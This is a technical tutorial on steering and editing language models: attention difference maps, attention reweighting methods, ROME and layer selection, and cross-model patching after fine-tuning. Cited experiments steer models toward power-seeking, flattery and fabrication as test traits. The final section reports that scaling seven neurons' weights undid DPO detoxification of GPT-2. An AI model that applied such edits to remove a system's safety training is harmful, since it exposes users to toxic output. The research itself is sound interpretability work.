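1. Feed exactly the same tokens to the model twice, with and without the intervention, and save the attention weights of every head.
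2. For each head, subtract the map without the intervention from the map with it.
3. Choose a group of tokens *G*, such as the words of an instruction, and add up the changes in its columns:

$$\Delta S_i(G)=\sum_{j\in G}\left(A^{\text{with}}_{ij}-A^{\text{without}}_{ij}\right)$$

4. Plot the result for every head in every layer.

Position *i* is usually the last token of the prompt. If a steering vector enters the residual stream after layer 13, all maps through layer 13 should be identical in the two runs. A difference in those layers points to a bug, as does a complete lack of differences in later layers.

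Freely generated responses don't meet the first condition. Once the two runs produce different words, the same row corresponds to different tokens in the two maps, so the difference between the maps reflects both the intervention and the change in wording. Feeding the same fixed response to both runs avoids this problem, as it does when patching a whole response.

Every row of an attention map sums to one, so every row of a difference map sums to zero, and attention gained in one place must be lost in another. For example, a head might put 0.60 of its attention on the first token, 0.10 on an instruction and 0.30 on everything else. If an intervention multiplies the instruction's weight by five and then rescales the row, the weights become 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21. The first token loses 0.17 even though its query-key score hasn't changed, so a negative cell doesn't prove that the intervention acted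 against that token. Ratios are more informative here. The first token still gets twice as much attention as the other non-instruction tokens combined, which shows that their relative scores haven't changed.

A difference map can show that attention changed, but not that the intervention affected the output through that change. Testing this requires a run that changes only the attention weights, or one that changes everything except them. In the freezing test described earlier, attention weights accounted for only about a tenth of a refusal vector's effect, so a change in attention may explain little of an intervention's effect.

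### Steering a model towards a sound

Audio-language models convert a recording into a series of audio tokens and process them together with the text of a question. Lin and Lee (2026), in *Steering Where to Listen*, measured how much attention each layer gives to the audio tokens:

$$P_l=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{j\in\text{audio}}\bar a^{\,l}_{ij}}{\sum_i\sum_j \bar a^{\,l}_{ij}}$$

where $\bar a^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the attention weight at layer *l*, averaged over all heads. The denominator is simply the number of rows, so $P_l$ is the average share of attention that goes to the audio.

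One experiment compared an unsteered Qwen2-Audio model with three methods of making it rely more on the audio. The first added an instruction to the prompt. The second added a steering vector made by contrasting a recording with silence. The third added a vector made by contrasting two instructions about the same recording, "Focus on the meaningful part of the audio" and "Focus on the entire audio". Only the third method clearly raised the share of attention on audio, mainly in the later layers. The comparison with prompting is harder to interpret than the others because the extra instruction adds text tokens, which can draw attention away from the audio.

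Lin and Lee then asked whether the change in attention would show where a sound occurs. They made 500 recordings of three sounds in a row, such as a dog, a cat and someone speaking French. To find the cat, they steered with a vector for the question of where the cat is, then divided each stretch of audio's share of attention by its share without steering. They did this because some stretches attract attention regardless of the question. If three stretches have shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 without steering and 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 with it, the first still has the largest share with steering, but the third has the highest ratio, 1.25.

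The stretch with the highest ratio covered 61% of the correct interval on average in Qwen2-Audio and 69% in a second model, Audio Flamingo 3. Randomly placed stretches covered 28%, and asking the models for the starting time gave 32% and 47%. The method was weaker for the middle sound in Audio Flamingo 3, where it covered 48%, not far above the 42% for random placement. Lin and Lee describe the middle position as the hardest for both models, but in their results Qwen2-Audio did best on it (73%) and worst on the first sound (37%).

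This is good evidence that steering shifts attention towards the named sound. There is no evidence that the shift affects the model's answers, because the researchers read the location off the attention maps themselves. They did not test whether the answers improved, or how much of any improvement would remain if the attention weights were frozen.

An intervention can use attention maps without changing attention. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) ranked 1,024 heads by how strongly their attention to the audio correlated with correct answers, and kept the top 20. In the layers containing those heads, they subtracted the residual stream for silence from the residual stream for the recording, then added a weighted sum of the differences to the model's final state. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about audio rose by about 8 points,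 from 49.2% to 57.3%, compared with about 2 points when they chose the layers using random heads. Because they added the sum after the last attention block and the model answered with its next token, the attention maps before and after the intervention would have been identical.

### When steering draws attention away from what matters

*Don't Lose Focus* studied steering vectors added only to the queries. A query affects the output only through the attention weights, so any effect of this steering must begin with a change in attention. The remaining question is which changes produce the intended behaviour and which do damage.

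For each head, the researchers defined a focus set, the smallest group of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention without steering. They then measured how much attention this set lost under steering. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a vector for power-seeking, the focus set lost at least 10 percentage points in 31% of the combinations of head and generated token, at least 15 points in 22%, and at least 25 points in 10%.

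Their correction follows from how a changed query affects two tokens differently. If *r* is the steering vector, λ its strength, and $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the keys of a focus token and another token, steering changes the gap between their scores by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; r\cdot(k_a-k_b)$$

The gap stays the same if *r* is at right angles to the difference between the keys. Suppose focus tokens differ from other tokens only along the first of two axes, and *r* is (1, 3). Setting the first number to 0 gives (0, 3), which can still move attention between two focus tokens that differ along the second axis. The method, called SKOP, uses ordinary tasks to estimate the directions that separate focus tokens from other tokens, then removes those directions from the steering vectors of the 20% of heads most at risk. With SKOP, the three percentages above fell to 10%, 4% and 1%.

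The correction also restored much of the lost ability. On 100 school maths problems, the model solved 75% without steering, 53% with ordinary query steering and 70% with SKOP. Under ordinary steering, the model wrongly claimed in 11% of its responses that the problem was missing information. In one, it said that the cost of a pizza delivery was missing, although the question gave it as $15. With SKOP this happened in 1% of responses, while the power-seeking score, rated from 1 to 4, hardly fell (from 2.50 to 2.43). In a separate test with a formatting vector, the model had to find a fact hidden in a 16,000-token text. It succeeded 98% of the time without steering, 73% with ordinary steering and 88% with SKOP.

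To link the damage to the lost attention, the researchers split each vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes. They used each part in turn to steer only the at-risk heads, this time towards truthfulness. They measured ability as the average accuracy on a common-sense test and the maths problems.

| Vector on the heads at risk | Truthfulness score | Ability | Cases where focus tokens lost at least 10 points |
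|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2% |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8% |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4% |
| Removed part, scaled to the length of the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5% |

Across the four steered conditions, the more attention the focus set loses, the more ability falls, so the lost attention probably causes much of the damage. The part of the vector that produces most of the intended effect disturbs the focus set far less. The researchers suspect that this part works by moving attention from one focus token to another, but leave this open. One could test it by steering with the whole vector and rescaling each row of the attention map so that the focus set keeps its original total.

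### Reweighting attention directly

Some methods dispense with a vector and change the attention weights themselves, usually to make a model heed a particular part of the prompt. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced the first widely used one, PASTA. It multiplies the weight of every token outside the highlighted group *G* by a small number α and divides the row by its new total $C_i$:

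$$A'_{ij}=\begin{cases}A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j\in G\\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the recommended α of 0.01, an instruction that received 5% of a head's attention now receives 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or 84%. The rest of the prompt drops from 95% to 16%.

PASTA chooses which heads to steer by their effect on performance, without looking at their attention maps. It steers each head alone on about 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranks the heads by performance, and keeps those near the top for every task. In LLaMA-7B, steering 50 to 100 heads worked best, and steering all heads did worse. The average score over four tasks rose from 67 to 95, or to 86 when the heads were chosen without using the task being tested. Putting asterisks around the important text instead lowered the score to 49.

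PASTA's search for heads is slow. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) counts one run for each head and example, or about a million runs per task for a model with 1,024 heads. In the paper's tests, when only a few hand-written examples were used to choose heads, PASTA with the recommended α made the model worse at following instructions.

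Later methods avoid the search. InstABoost, from *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025), adds the same constant to the instruction's scores in every head. SpotLight, by Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026), also steers every head but adjusts the constant so that the instruction gets at least a target share ψ. If its present share is *p*, the constant has to be

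$$b=\log\frac{\psi(1-p)}{p(1-\psi)}$$

For a head that puts 5% of its attention on the instruction and a target of 30%, *b* is about 2.1. A constant *b* of 2.1 would also raise another head from 50% to 89%, whereas SpotLight would leave that head unchanged.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes any weights. This makes their method, SEKA, compatible with FlashAttention, a fast implementation that never stores the full table of weights. It adds about 0.03 seconds per example, compared with about 1 second for PASTA. In simplified form, the new key is

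$$k'_j=k_j+g\,Pk_j$$

where *P* picks out directions associated with relevance and *g* sets the strength. To choose heads, Li and colleagues measure how far the keys of the same words move when a relevant question replaces an irrelevant one, and steer only the heads where the movement exceeds a threshold. These are mostly in the middle and later layers. The edit raises a token's score only if the query points the same way as the amplified part of the key. If it points the opposite way, the score falls, so a difference map is a useful check that the highlighted words really gained attention.

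### Choosing heads by attention, and what the edit takes away

These methods change only attention, so any change in the output must come from the change in attention. But they redistribute attention over the whole row, and the part of the redistribution that produces the effect may not be the intended one. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) examined this in models asked to describe what one of six speakers in a recording talks about. Without the intervention, the models described the right speaker in only 6% to 16% of trials. In 100 heads, Das added a constant *B* to the attention scores of the chosen speaker's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other five speakers.

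He compared two ways of choosing the heads. One ranks them by mass, the share of attention that goes to the speaker in the question. The other ranks them by selectivity, which is mass divided by the head's total attention to all six speakers. A head that always gives each speaker 0.10 has a mass of 0.10 and a selectivity of 0.17. A head that gives the speaker in the question 0.05 and each of the others 0.002 has half the mass but a selectivity of 0.83.

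| Model | Heads in both top 100s | Right speaker, selectivity ranking | Right speaker, mass ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% |

Ranking by selectivity found better heads than ranking by mass in all three models, but in Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN the heads chosen by mass still did far better than random ones, which reached 6% and 17%. In Ultravox, the heads with the most mass are on average about 17 layers earlier than the selective ones, which may explain why they did poorly, but Das did not compare them with random heads from those early layers. Weighting attention by the length of the vector each head writes, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, raised the accuracy of the mass ranking in Ultravox from 1.7% to at most 20.3%.

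Das also traced where the chosen speaker's extra attention came from in Ultravox. At *B* = 2, 82.1% of the gain came from the other speakers. At *B* = 5, where steering accuracy was already near its maximum, 17.3% came from the other speakers, 41.6% from the prompt's text and 41.2% from the attention sink.

The shift probably reflects how little attention went to the other speakers before the edit. Suppose a head puts 0.02 of its attention on the chosen speaker, 0.10 on the other five together and 0.88 on the prompt and the sink. At *B* = 2, the chosen speaker gains 0.12, 71% of it from the other speakers. At *B* = 5, the gain is 0.75, but at most 0.10, or 13%, can come from the other speakers, so the rest has to come from the prompt and the sink. The figure of 0.173 therefore doesn't mean that the edit failed to suppress the other speakers.

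It is still unclear why the steering works. The model may succeed because the heads read more from the right speaker or less from the wrong ones. The heads may also write more because they attend less to the sink. Das proposes changing the sink's score while leaving all six speakers' scores unchanged, to see how much of the steering effect remains, but has not yet run that experiment.

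## Choosing the layer to steer or edit

Attribution and patching narrow down the candidate layers, but someone still has to pick one. The obvious rule, intervening where the measured effect is largest, did badly on edits that replace one fact with another, which is where researchers have tested it most thoroughly.

### Causal tracing and ROME

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find out where GPT models store facts. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing corrupts the landmark's name with random noise, restores activations at one position, usually for several adjacent layers at once, and measures how far the right answer recovers:

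$$\text{tracing effect}=p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise, restored activations})-p(\text{Seattle}\mid\text{noise})$$

On average, restoring MLP outputs in the early to middle layers had the largest effects. Meng and colleagues therefore chose these layers for ROME, a method that edits the second matrix *W* of a single MLP block. ROME treats this matrix as a memory. The neuron activations at the last token of the subject serve as a key *k*, and the block's output is the value stored under that key. ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that *k* produces *v*. With keys and values as column vectors, the new matrix is

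$$W'=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

where *C* records which neurons tend to be active together, and how strongly, on other text. Multiplying *W′* by *k* gives exactly *v*. Any other key *k′* receives a fraction $k'^{\top}C^{-1}k\,/\,k^{\top}C^{-1}k$ of the same change.

The matrix *C* reduces the edit's effect on the keys that occur most often. Suppose the edited subject has the key (1, 1) and another subject has the key (1, 0). If *C* weights both neurons equally, the other subject receives half of the change. If the first neuron's average squared activation is four times the second's, the other subject receives a fifth of the change.

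In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

### Testing the rule one fact at a time

Averages over many facts can hide large differences between them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of them, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The exact peaks depend on the number of layers restored together, but the spread raised the question of whether an edit works better at the layer where a fact's trace peaks, such as layer 18.

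To find out, they used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers, including layer 6 and the last one. They measured success with a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.80, the score is 0.78/0.98, or about 0.80. They measured the tracing effect at each layer as the largest effect at any token, divided by the probability that the noise had removed.

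At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. In regressions over all layers and facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

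The first of these figures needs careful interpretation because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last. Knowing the layer therefore mostly distinguishes the one layer where editing fails from the eight where it nearly always works, which leaves little variance for other factors to explain.

Their results for reworded prompts are more informative because editing success varied more, which left more for tracing to explain. The edited layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, when they located facts by setting activations to zero, or among the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

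### Other kinds of edit

Replacing a fact may be the wrong kind of edit for this test, since the fact's location might matter more for erasing it, for example. Hase and colleagues tried four other editing goals, each with ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Goal of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone, range over four methods | Largest gain from adding the tracing effect |
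|---|---|---|
| Replace "Spain" with "Sweden" | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Produce whatever the model answers when the name is noisy | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
| Produce "Spain" although the name is noisy | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

The last goal has no practical use, but it closely resembles causal tracing, which also involves recovering the right answer from a noisy name. The tracing effect helped noticeably only for this goal, and only with fine-tuning. Even then, using one good default layer for all facts worked better than choosing a layer from each fact's trace.

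Hase and colleagues conclude that finding which activations carry a fact through the model is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights will best alter what the model says. The two can point to different layers because all layers add to the same residual stream. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 1 to the score of "Spain" over "Sweden". An edit that makes layer 15 subtract 5 turns Spain's lead of 3 into a deficit of 2, although layer 15 contributed nothing to the original answer.

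They hypothesize this kind of overriding but find it puzzling. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so one would expect it to matter where information enters the stream.

### How far the result reaches

A successful edit at one layer does not confirm that a behaviour is located there, because editing other layers might also have worked. Many earlier studies located a behaviour, changed the model at that point, and took the change in behaviour as support for the location. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, regard an effective intervention as necessary but not sufficient for believing a claim about location.

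Localisation may still help with interventions despite this result. Causal tracing failed to pick the layer, but it gave useful guidance about the component and the position. It drew attention to MLP blocks and to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets others. The study covers only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. Causal tracing is also rather imprecise, since noise and restoring several layers at once can both exaggerate a peak.

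Location may also matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge permanently. In the example above, the edit at layer 15 leaves the contributions of layers 5 to 7 in place, so anything that disables the edit brings "Spain" back. The rewrite score doesn't separate this from real removal, because it measures only how far the answer's probability has fallen. In 2024, Guo and colleagues argued for choosing which components to retrain based on the mechanism they carry out, such as looking up a fact. Hase and colleagues tested a different use of localisation, and the two findings are compatible.

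When replacing a fact, it may be more useful to ask which layer does the least damage. Hase and colleagues checked how well the edited model still predicted the descriptions of the subject it had produced before the edit. Later layers generally did better on this measure, whereas earlier layers did better on most of the others. Including this measure in the overall score shifted the best layers towards the middle of the model.

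### Ranking layers for steering

The most direct way to choose a steering layer is a full sweep, which involves steering at each layer in turn, at several strengths, and scoring the generated text. For the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a sweep with five strengths and 200 prompts requires generating 26,000 responses. Several methods are designed to predict the outcome with less compute, but few studies have compared them with a sweep.

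Probe accuracy is the most common shortcut, but the earlier emotion-steering results suggest that it is a poor one. Some recent methods use probes more loosely. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) use each layer's steering vector as a classifier and steer at every layer where the classifier's F1 score exceeds 0.7. They calculate this score on the same data that produced the vector, so it is probably too high. Steering Gemma-2-2B became less effective when they raised the threshold above about 0.8, which they attribute to steering too rarely. Raising the threshold changes how many layers are steered, so this result doesn't show that F1 ranks the layers correctly.

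Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, combine probes with a small search. They rank the layers by the probes' F1 on held-out words, then try steering at all layers, the top half and the top five, and keep whichever set changes the sentiment most often. They therefore choose among the three sets by steering results, but the probe ranking determines which layers are in the two smaller sets.

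Another approach is to look at how a written instruction affects the model. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) generate a response with an instruction, such as a request for flattery, then feed that response to the model with and without the instruction. To isolate one layer's contribution, they give it the activations from the instructed run but replace those at the instruction's tokens with uninstructed ones. The resulting change in the layer's output shows how much the response draws on the instruction at that layer.

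These contributions form a profile when plotted over all layers. A single steering vector can fully imitate the instruction only if no later layer uses the instruction again, so the last layer with a large contribution, or the one after it, is a natural place to steer. This was also the best layer for single-layer steering in eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, according to results from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that Heyman and Vandeputte report.

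The match is promising but weaker than it sounds. The nine combinations cover three models, and the paper states elsewhere that Chen and colleagues had not evaluated one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, so three of the nine cases seem to have no published layer to match. Profiles within each model were also very similar across traits, so the cases are far from independent. The paper also notes the match afterwards, rather than using the profile to choose a layer and then testing that choice.

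Patching can also rank layers by their effect on generated text, using a fixed response as in the tracing of refusal vectors. Unlike a probe, this measures a layer's causal effect on the kind of output that steering is meant to change. But it still measures what the layer normally passes on, and the results of factual edits are a reason to test the ranking by steering.

Training can also find the location. Stoehr and colleagues multiply the activation at every layer and token position by its own learned number. Training rewards switching between two answers, such as "Italy" and "France" after "Rome is in", and penalises changes to the model's other predictions. A further penalty keeps most activations unchanged, so the exceptions show where the intervention acts. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the method learns 912 numbers, compared with about 1.46 million for a separate steering vector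 at each location. In a sentence about Anne and Tom, the largest changes that promoted the right name were around layers 15 to 20. The tests used two simple tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a trait such as flattery.

| Method | Comparison with steering results |
|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Compared with a sweep; often picked layers where steering was weak |
| Logit lens | Compared with a sweep by Billa; nearly optimal for four of five types of task, almost useless for the fifth |
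| F1 threshold | Vogels and colleagues compared different thresholds |
| Probe ranking plus a small search | Laurent and colleagues compared three sets of layers |
| Profile of an instruction's effect | Heyman and Vandeputte compared it with published layers, apparently in six cases at most |

### Steering at every layer

Adding a vector at every layer avoids having to choose a single layer. It also makes the change harder for later layers to undo, which is why Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*.

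Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two approaches on three traits: being evil, flattering the user and making things up. The scores below, from 0 to 100, show how strongly responses expressed each trait when they were as coherent as those produced by an instruction. In every steered condition, the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the instruction's effect on the activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
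|---|---|---|---|
| Same strength at every token, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Same strength at every token, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength depends on the token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Strength depends on the token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering at all layers was much more effective than steering at a single layer in all three models. But part of the gap may come from training, since the all-layer versions learn a vector for each layer and adjust these vectors to one another. For two of the models, the single layers were those that had worked best with a different kind of vector, the difference between average activations, so they may not be the best layers for the trained vectors.

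The advantage was also less consistent in getting models to follow formatting instructions. With token-dependent strength, Mistral-7B followed 62.7% of them when steered at one layer and 61.1% when steered at every layer. In Gemma-2-9B, steering at every layer raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.9%, but coherence fell from 95.5 to 82.3.

The damage from steering can add up when every layer receives a vector. Gurgurov and colleagues tested two Llama models on general knowledge and measured an average accuracy of 70.7% without steering. Adding a constant vector for one attribute at all layers lowered accuracy to 62.3%, and combining two attributes, a language and a behaviour, lowered it to 41.6%. When small trained gates adjusted the strength at each layer to the current activations, accuracy was 68.1% with one attribute and 63.9% with two. Steering at all layers therefore still requires choosing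 a strength for each layer, which the gates learn to do in training.

### Layers chosen after seeing the results

If a researcher sweeps over layers and reports the best layer's score on the same prompts used to choose it, that score will tend to be too high. Suppose steering succeeds on exactly half of all prompts at every layer. With 100 test prompts, each measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If these errors were independent, the best of 32 layers would score about 60% on average, and the best of three would score about 54%. In practice, the layers are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are similar and the bias is smaller, but it does not disappear.

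Choosing a favourable layer can also distort a comparison between models. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the question. For example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while asking it how to calculate probabilities. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and gave a better answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with below 1% for each of the four smaller models.

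McKenzie and colleagues had planned to steer all models about 60% of the way through their layers. For Llama-3.3-70B, however, they moved to layer 33, at 41% of its depth, because the results there were higher quality and easier to interpret. For Gemma-2-27B, they ran all the experiments at both layer 22 and layer 34 and kept layer 22, where restarts were more common. The three smallest models stayed near 60%. They acknowledge that choosing layers this way could introduce bias.

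They also suggest that intervening at an earlier layer leaves the model more computation to correct the disturbance. If so, part of the difference between the 70B model and the three smallest ones may come from depth. The comparison with Gemma-2-27B is fairer because that model also had a favourable layer, although there were only a few layers to choose from.

Other findings depend less on the choice of layer. On 20 new prompts, Llama-3.3-70B restarted successfully in 5.0% of responses, so layer 33 did not suit only the original 38 prompts. When the researchers switched off 26 internal features associated with self-correction, the rate on the original prompts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Both figures come from the same layer, which the researchers had chosen before this experiment. But they chose it partly because the behaviour was clear there, so the rate at a typical layer could be lower than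 3.8%.

### A worked selection

Suppose we want Gemma-2-2B to write more positive reviews. We have 200 prompts for choosing a layer and another 200 for the final test, and neither set overlaps with the examples used to build the steering vectors. The numbers below are invented.

We first need a measure of damage. Stoehr and colleagues use the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention, but this also penalises the intended change. If "Italy" and "France" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and the intervention swaps them, the divergence is 0.21 even though no other token's probability has changed. Measuring damage on text unrelated to reviews is cleaner.

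For each candidate layer, we steer the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text and increase the strength until the average prediction loss has risen by 0.05 per token, which raises perplexity by about 5%. We then use that strength to generate reviews for the first 200 prompts. We generate each review in full because the model may recover halfway through. We also ask the model 1,000 factual questions as a second check on damage.

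| Steered layer | Strength at the damage limit | Positive reviews | Change in factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | – |
| 6 | 0.05 | 36% | −1 point |
| 10 | 0.10 | 55% | −1 point |
| 14 | 0.20 | 71% | −1 point |
| 18 | 0.30 | 74% | −6 points |
| 22 | 0.40 | 52% | −3 points |

Comparing layers at equal damage avoids the common mistake of choosing a layer that scores higher only because it does more damage. At a fixed strength of 0.30, for example, layer 14 might have looked clearly best, with 85% positive reviews, but it would have exceeded the damage limit.

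At the limit, layer 18 scores highest, but it leads layer 14 by only 3 points, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference on the factual questions is clearer and favors layer 14, so we choose it. We then test layer 14 once on the remaining 200 prompts. If 68% of the reviews are positive, compared with 31% without steering, we report a gain of 37 points. The 41-point gain on the first set is probably too high, because we used those prompts to choose the layer.

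The same procedure works for editing a fact. The wanted effect is the new answer's probability on the original prompt and on reworded versions of it. The damage is any change in the model's answers about similar subjects or in its description of the edited subject. A method like ROME can insert the new answer at almost any layer, so the choice of layer would depend mostly on the damage scores and the results on reworded prompts.

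## Locating what fine-tuning changed

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every layer, usually only slightly, so researchers have to look afterwards for the changes that produce the new behaviour. The main tool is cross-model patching, which works like ordinary activation patching except that the two runs use different models on the same prompt.

### Swapping activations between two models

The tuned model provides the clean run, and the original (base) model provides the corrupted one. The recovery formula then gives the transfer, which is the share of the new behaviour that the base model shows when it receives one layer's activations from the tuned model.

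*Alignment is Localized* (2025) applied this to a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The paper's score is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, which extends the logit difference to whole responses. It reports that the effect is concentrated in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B.

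Replacing the base model's whole residual stream after layer ℓ with the tuned model's, at every position, is equivalent to running the tuned model's layers up to ℓ and the base model's layers above it. A high transfer at layer 15 therefore shows that the changes in layers 1 to 15 are together enough to produce the behaviour, but layer 15 itself may not have changed.

The toy model from earlier sections scores 2.3. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the flag that layer 1 writes and makes layer 2 multiply it by 3 instead of 2. The score then rises by 4, to 0.3 + 3 × 2 = 6.3.

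- With the tuned layer 1 and the base layer 2, the score is 4.3, or 50% of the rise.
- With the base layer 1 and the tuned layer 2, it is 3.3, or 25% of the rise.
- The remaining 25% appears only when both layers have changed.
- Copying just the output of the tuned layer 2 into the base model gives 6.3, or 100%, because that output already reflects the larger flag.

### Checking that the models are compatible

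Cross-model patching works only if the base model's later layers can use the tuned model's activations. Suppose fine-tuning swapped two axes of the residual stream and adjusted all the weights to match. The tuned model would behave exactly as before, but its activations would be scrambled relative to the base model's. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and often changes them very little, so this is unlikely on a large scale, but it needs checking.

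A simple check is to make the same swap on ordinary text that both models predict equally well. If the prediction loss jumps, the activations are incompatible, and low transfer can't show where fine-tuning changed the model. Even if the loss doesn't jump, the models could still represent a particular concept differently.

Another clue is whether steering vectors trained in one model also work in the other. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for mathematics in one member of a model family, inserted them into another, and measured the effect as a percentage of the gain from the recipient's own vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 family, vectors from the maths model gave the base model 74% of that gain but made the instruction-tuned model worse (−34%). Poor transfer doesn't prove that two models are incompatible, because what the vector adds may be less useful in the recipient.

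### Tracking what is in which box

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied an ability that improved as a side effect of fine-tuning. Their prompts state the contents of seven boxes, for example that the key is in Box B and the cup is in Box T, and end with "Box B contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three models derived from it. Two of these, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were fine-tuned on arithmetic. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and FLoat-7B was trained without it.

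They used path patching on Llama-7B to find 90 attention heads that mattered for the task, then removed a fifth as redundant. The remaining 72 form four groups. One group reads the structure of the sentences, a second detects the position of the correct object, a third passes this position to the end of the prompt, and a fourth attends to the object and copies it. They then tested this circuit of 72 heads in all four models, replacing the output of every other head with its average. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

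| Model | Further training | Full model | Same 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% at most, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But a faithfulness of 0.89 overstates the old circuit's role in the improvement. Goat-7B gained 16 points over Llama-7B, and the 72 heads account for only 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original heads. The added heads played the same roles as the old ones. The test also left every MLP block active, so it can't separate improvements in the heads from those in the MLP blocks.

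Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching to look for the step that had improved. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the tuned model's level. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably. They infer that the tuned models encode both the object and its position better.

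The object-fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their outputs contain every improvement made before them, like the output of layer 2 in the toy model. The full recovery from these heads therefore doesn't show that the heads themselves improved. The result for the position heads is more informative because it shows that some of the improvement had already happened by that step. To test whether the fetching heads also improved, one could give the tuned heads the base model's inputs.

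### Preference training and toxic neurons

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Comparing the weights revealed almost nothing, because every parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value.

Lee and colleagues applied the logit lens to 295 prompts that had led the original model to produce a particular swear word. A few MLP blocks did most to promote the word, and after DPO they promoted it far less. To explain this, the researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic text and looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the probe's direction. These vectors had hardly changed, but the neurons were less active because small changes in many earlier MLP neurons had shifted the residual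 stream.

They then made seven toxic neurons easier to activate by multiplying their input weights by ten, and toxicity returned to 0.458. This shows that the tuned model can still produce toxic text, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by making these neurons less active, for the same reason that a successful edit doesn't confirm where a fact is stored.

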